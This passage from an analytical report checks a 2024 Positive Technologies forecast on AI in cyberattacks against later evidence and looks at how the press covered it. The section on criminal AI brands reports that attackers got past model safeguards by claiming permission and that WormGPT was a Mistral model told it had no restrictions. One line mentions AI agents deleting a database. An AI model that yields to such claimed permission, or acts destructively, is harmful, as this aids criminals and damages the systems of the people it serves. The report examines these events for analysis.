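Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 for how dangerous its use of AI was. The user's technical skill correlated with the rest of the score at only 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

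The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. Anthropic's score reflects what people tried to do with the model and the harm it could cause, and Claude graded their skill from their prompts. Talos looked at what attackers achieved, but only for those careless enough to leave their logs exposed. AI can let weak attackers attempt things they could not before, while strong attackers are more likely to succeed. Reznikov was right about who would do the most impressive work, but he underrated how much the others would gain, especially against badly protected targets.

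His first condition for a plateau, that skilled attackers would find nothing new in AI, has not come about.

### Ordinary models behind the criminal brands

In February 2026 somebody leaked the inner workings of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. The leak showed that it was Mistral-7B, a small, freely available model, with a collection of cybersecurity news to draw on and an instruction that it had no restrictions. Its sellers advertised network scanning that did not exist. Of more than 4,000 accounts, only about 200 had paid for a subscription. Mistral released this model in September 2023, a month after the original WormGPT closed, so the leak probably comes from a successor using the same name.

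The ITMO study reports the same finding for a criminal AI service unnamed in its summary: a Mistral model, articles about cybersecurity, and about 200 paying users out of more than 4,000. SecurityLab gives prices of $60 to $700 for such services. The figures match so closely that this is almost certainly the same leak, so it should not count as a second piece of evidence.

The attacks themselves provide stronger support for Reznikov's view that criminals would mostly misuse legal models. The attackers in Mexico used Claude and GPT-4.1, LameHug used Qwen, and PromptSpy used Gemini. Talos found that the safeguards in such models did little to stop attackers, who often needed only to claim they had permission. Positive Technologies now expects sellers to offer ways around those safeguards instead of supposedly purpose-built models.

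### Attacks on AI systems

Reznikov predicted that attacks on AI agents would move out of the laboratory. Criminals have mostly attacked the software around the agents. In spring 2026 they planted malicious code in two versions of LiteLLM, a program that connects agents to language models, and data leaked from the AI company Mercor as a result. Researchers who examined 428 services that pass requests between agents and models found 29 that spied on users or inserted malicious code. Criminals also steal access to models. A developer in Mexico who normally spent $180 a month said intruders had run up a bill of $82,000 in two days.

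The predicted attacks have begun, but in its update Positive Technologies reports no real-world counterpart of Lukatsky's example, Morris II, an experimental worm that spread between email assistants. The company writes that most of the threats to agents it had described earlier were still potential, and that most incidents so far came from the agents' own mistakes, such as deleting a database.

### Attack and defence at the end of 2026

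The ITMO study concludes that attackers are ahead of defenders in handing work to AI, which Positive Technologies summed up as defence lagging behind attack. Attackers already use AI to look for weak points, write malware and steal data, while defenders mostly use it to advise human analysts. Of the 20 foreign SIEM products in the comparison, 17 have an AI assistant, but only seven offer AI threat response without caveats, according to SecurityLab.

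The comparison is not quite even, because the study compares what attackers have done with features that vendors advertise. Defenders are also slower to automate partly by choice, since an agent that wrongly blocks a server can shut down the business it is protecting, while an attacker loses little from a failed attempt.

The authors calculate that, at the current pace, agents will be able to complete attack tasks worth 48 hours of human work by the end of 2027. This forecast is easier to check than anything in the 2024 report because it gives a date and measures tasks in hours of human work. They also consider four scenarios up to 2030, from a halt in AI progress to an acceleration, and expect cyber risks to grow in all of them.

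### Verdict on each prediction

| Prediction | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI as separate modules | Borne out | LameHug and PromptSpy work this way, but a lack of training data did not hold back broader use |
| Stages joined into a chain | Borne out up to level 4, if the November attribution is right; level 5 not yet testable | The 2026 update was too cautious about full automation |
| More phishing and deepfakes | Borne out for deepfakes overall; not yet testable for phishing or for deepfakes against organisations | Nobody has a reliable count of either |
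| The greatest gains for skilled attackers | Borne out for the most advanced attacks; too cautious about everyone else | Free tools and capable models help people who could not build their own |
| Legal models misused more than criminal ones | Borne out | Nearly every well-documented case involves an ordinary model |
| Attacks on AI systems | Borne out | Criminals have attacked the software around agents, though rarely the agents themselves |

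## What did Alexey Lukatsky contribute, and how did Russian media cover the research?

Lukatsky has no documented part in the research. The English edition of the 2024 report credits Reznikov, who made its forecasts, including one he illustrated with the Morris II worm. In the press, the company's main spokesmen on AI were Alexey Novikov, its managing director, and Denis Baranov, its chief executive. Trade sites often reprinted the company's announcements, and several headlines overstated the findings.

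### Lukatsky's career

Lukatsky was born in 1967 and graduated in applied mathematics from MIREA University in 1996, specialising in information protection, according to *Lukatsky, Alexey V*, a profile by the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank on international security. He joined the PIR Center's working group on information security and internet governance in 2012 and its advisory board in 2014.

Much of the work in the profile concerns rules and standards. Lukatsky belongs to a central bank working group on security requirements for Russia's national payment system, and to standards committees on financial services, IT security and information protection. He reviews draft regulations on information security and personal data, and sits on an advisory council on personal data at Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. He therefore knows how regulators and banks think about security, but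 this work doesn't show that he has done research on AI.

The profile lists his employer as the American company Cisco, where he was a business consultant on information security. It doesn't mention Positive Technologies, so it doesn't show when he worked there or whether he still does.

If Lukatsky commented on the heat map, he most likely did so on his blog or Telegram channel. Without a dated statement from him, it is impossible to say whether he agreed with Reznikov, went beyond him or had doubts. His colleagues' statements are a poor guide to his view because they differed among themselves. It is also unclear whether he was among the ITMO study's roughly 50 authors.

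### Who spoke for the company

Novikov's background is in investigating attacks. According to ICC Moscow's *Alexey Novikov*, a conference biography, he started in 2005 as a first-line engineer in a security operations centre, a team that watches networks for intruders. He later worked in Russia's national computer emergency response team and helped develop GosSOPKA, the state system for detecting and responding to cyberattacks. He joined Positive Technologies in 2016 to head its Expert Security Center, which investigates incidents.

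In November 2023, about a year before the heat map, Novikov told the state news agency TASS that criminals were starting to use neural networks in attacks, and that this made both mass phishing and targeted attacks much simpler. Reznikov was more cautious about targeted attacks in 2024 because he thought people still wrote better emails for them. The December 2024 experiment in which AI matched human experts supports Novikov's view, although he gave TASS no evidence for it.

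TASS published Novikov's second interview, *Positive Technologies predicts future battle between AI hackers, cyberdefenders*, in January 2026. Novikov said that defenders were slower than attackers to adopt AI, especially in large corporations, which take a long time to introduce new products. He said many customers still relied on traditional tools and manual work that were not designed for such automated attacks. He mentioned the "fake boss" scam, in which fraudsters have used AI-generated voices since late 2023.

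He expected AI systems to face each other in attack and defence, with the outcome depending less on individual tools than on the quality of the data, the sophistication of the models and how thoroughly companies built them into their security work. The TASS reporter was more cautious, calling the confrontation "likely", while Novikov said "we will see" it.

Novikov also made a forecast with a rough timeframe, which Reznikov's report lacks. Security specialists had begun experimenting with AI in 2025 to find vulnerabilities, and he expected attackers to do the same widely within months or a year. He also expected them to look for configuration errors and weaknesses in system design. The thefts in Mexico showed that attackers had already started. The later rise in exploitation attempts and the November attack in Russia fit his forecast of wider use.

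TASS's account of the interview does not mention the heat map. Novikov based his argument on what he had seen of customers and attackers, so it neither confirms nor tests Reznikov's percentages. His complaint about slow customers also suits a company with newer products to sell, though the ITMO study reached a similar conclusion about defence that December.

By June, Novikov was explaining to Kommersant, a Russian business newspaper, why hackers were attacking the contractors of large companies. The headline was his remark that businesses care about a guaranteed result, not the process of protection. Reznikov had made the same pitch when he recommended "result-driven cybersecurity strategies" in the announcement of the 2024 report. Novikov said companies could prove that their defences worked by holding "cyber trials", in which hackers try to break in with the company's permission.

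In October 2026, Baranov spoke to a more political audience at the main session of the Digital Solutions forum, where Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin and his deputy Dmitry Grigorenko also took part. His subjects included AI in hacking and defence, and attackers' growing interest in Russian software. The first point in the company's account of the speech, on its investor blog at SecurityLab, is that Russia now has every product it needs to protect individual companies, industries and the country.

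This is more optimistic than what Novikov said in January. Both statements could be true if the products exist but customers have been slow to install them. However, the claim that nothing is missing is hard to reconcile with the company's finding two months later that defence lags behind attack.

Later that month Baranov opened Positive Security Day, the company's main technology conference. He told the audience that the IT industry was facing its first truly disruptive technology in half a century, according to Позитивные инвестиции's *Что мы представили на Positive Security Day*, a post on the same investor blog. The conference also covered how AI was changing everything the company sells. A week earlier, the company had taken a calmer view of AI agents that attack websites, writing in a post on the blog, which SecurityLab carried, that the attack methods were not fundamentally new. Both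 claims can be true, because agents can try old methods on thousands of websites around the clock.

### How "eventually" became "soon"

The company's announcement said that attackers "could eventually" use AI in 59% of techniques, but didn't mention the yellow group, which Reznikov considered out of practical reach. TahawulTech, a technology site in the Middle East, then printed the announcement under a headline saying that criminals "could soon" use AI in over half of techniques.

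The announcement did include the shares for the maroon and red groups, which have evidence behind them. But it introduced the maroon group's 5% with the word "previously", although it was the report's current figure. It also predicted that both shares would surge, and the 2026 heat map roughly matched that prediction.

It isn't clear who wrote the headline. Security MEA, another trade site, kept "could eventually" in the sentence about 59%, so the change probably didn't come from the text the company sent out. The company may still have supplied the headline, which begins with its name and a colon.

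A headline about the 2025 defence report has the same form. The Middle Eastern site MENews247 reprinted Positive Technologies' announcement of the report almost word for word, under the headline that AI "can be applied in 55%" of countermeasures. For nearly half of that 55%, products were still in development. The announcement's title on the company's own website doesn't include the figure, so either the company sent the press another version or MENews247's editors picked out the number themselves.

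TahawulTech quoted nobody from outside the company and kept all of its product promotion.

### Russian coverage

It is unclear whether any Russian outlet also changed "eventually" to "soon" when reporting the 59% figure, but Russian headlines and summaries distorted other claims by the company.

The clearest case is TASS's *Cyberattacks to grow amid neural networks development* (2023), which reports the agency's first interview with Novikov. Its opening sentence attributes a possible 20% rise in attacks in 2024 to hackers' growing use of neural networks, but Novikov's quoted words don't support this. He based the forecast on the existing trend, including growth of 20.8% in 2022, almost all of it before OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November that year. He then mentioned that neural networks made attacks easier. He also expected political tension to bring more spying and more attacks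 by hacktivists, who hack for a political cause. The forecast therefore roughly continued the previous growth rate, and the interview includes no estimate of how much AI would add.

In October 2026 the news agency Prime reported that a co-founder of the company thinks traditional approaches to security, based on rigid restrictions, do not work with AI agents. Prime reversed his point in the headline, apparently by mistake, writing that new approaches do not work.

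That month SecurityLab also ran a news story headlined "Reconnaissance, searching for weak points, attempted break-in. Hackers hand AI agents stage after stage". The line below it gave Positive Technologies' figure of "growth of 65%" without explaining what had grown. The figure refers to security events with signs of AI use recorded by the company's website protection service, not to successful attacks.

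The next day the company announced on its investor blog that AI agents were looking for ways to hack Russian websites five times more often. According to the figures SecurityLab published with the post, the share of exploitation attempts rose fivefold, while their number rose about eightfold. The headline therefore understated the increase. It also applied data on one company's customers to Russian websites in general.

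SecurityLab hosts Positive Technologies' blog and carries its advertisements, including one for a webinar on AI in the company's products. A SecurityLab story about one of the company's findings therefore shows that the company wanted to publicise it, but adds little independent support for it.

The coverage of the ITMO study seems to come from a shared announcement. CNews, a Russian technology news site, and the publisher Открытые системы ran almost identical headlines about ordinary language models being sold on the dark web as "hacker AI", so their stories amount to one source. CNews added that defence still lagged behind attack.

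CNews also carried the company's announcement of the November attack. In this case the company itself, not the press, had left "presumably" out of the headline. Kommersant and Lenta.ru did more than reprint the announcement and obtained comments from Goydenko. But he was describing his own team's investigation, so his comments were not an outside check.

There is no known criticism of the heat map in Russian media, and no known company response to any criticism. The lack of criticism is weak evidence that experts accepted the map, because outlets that reprint an announcement have not tested the research behind it.
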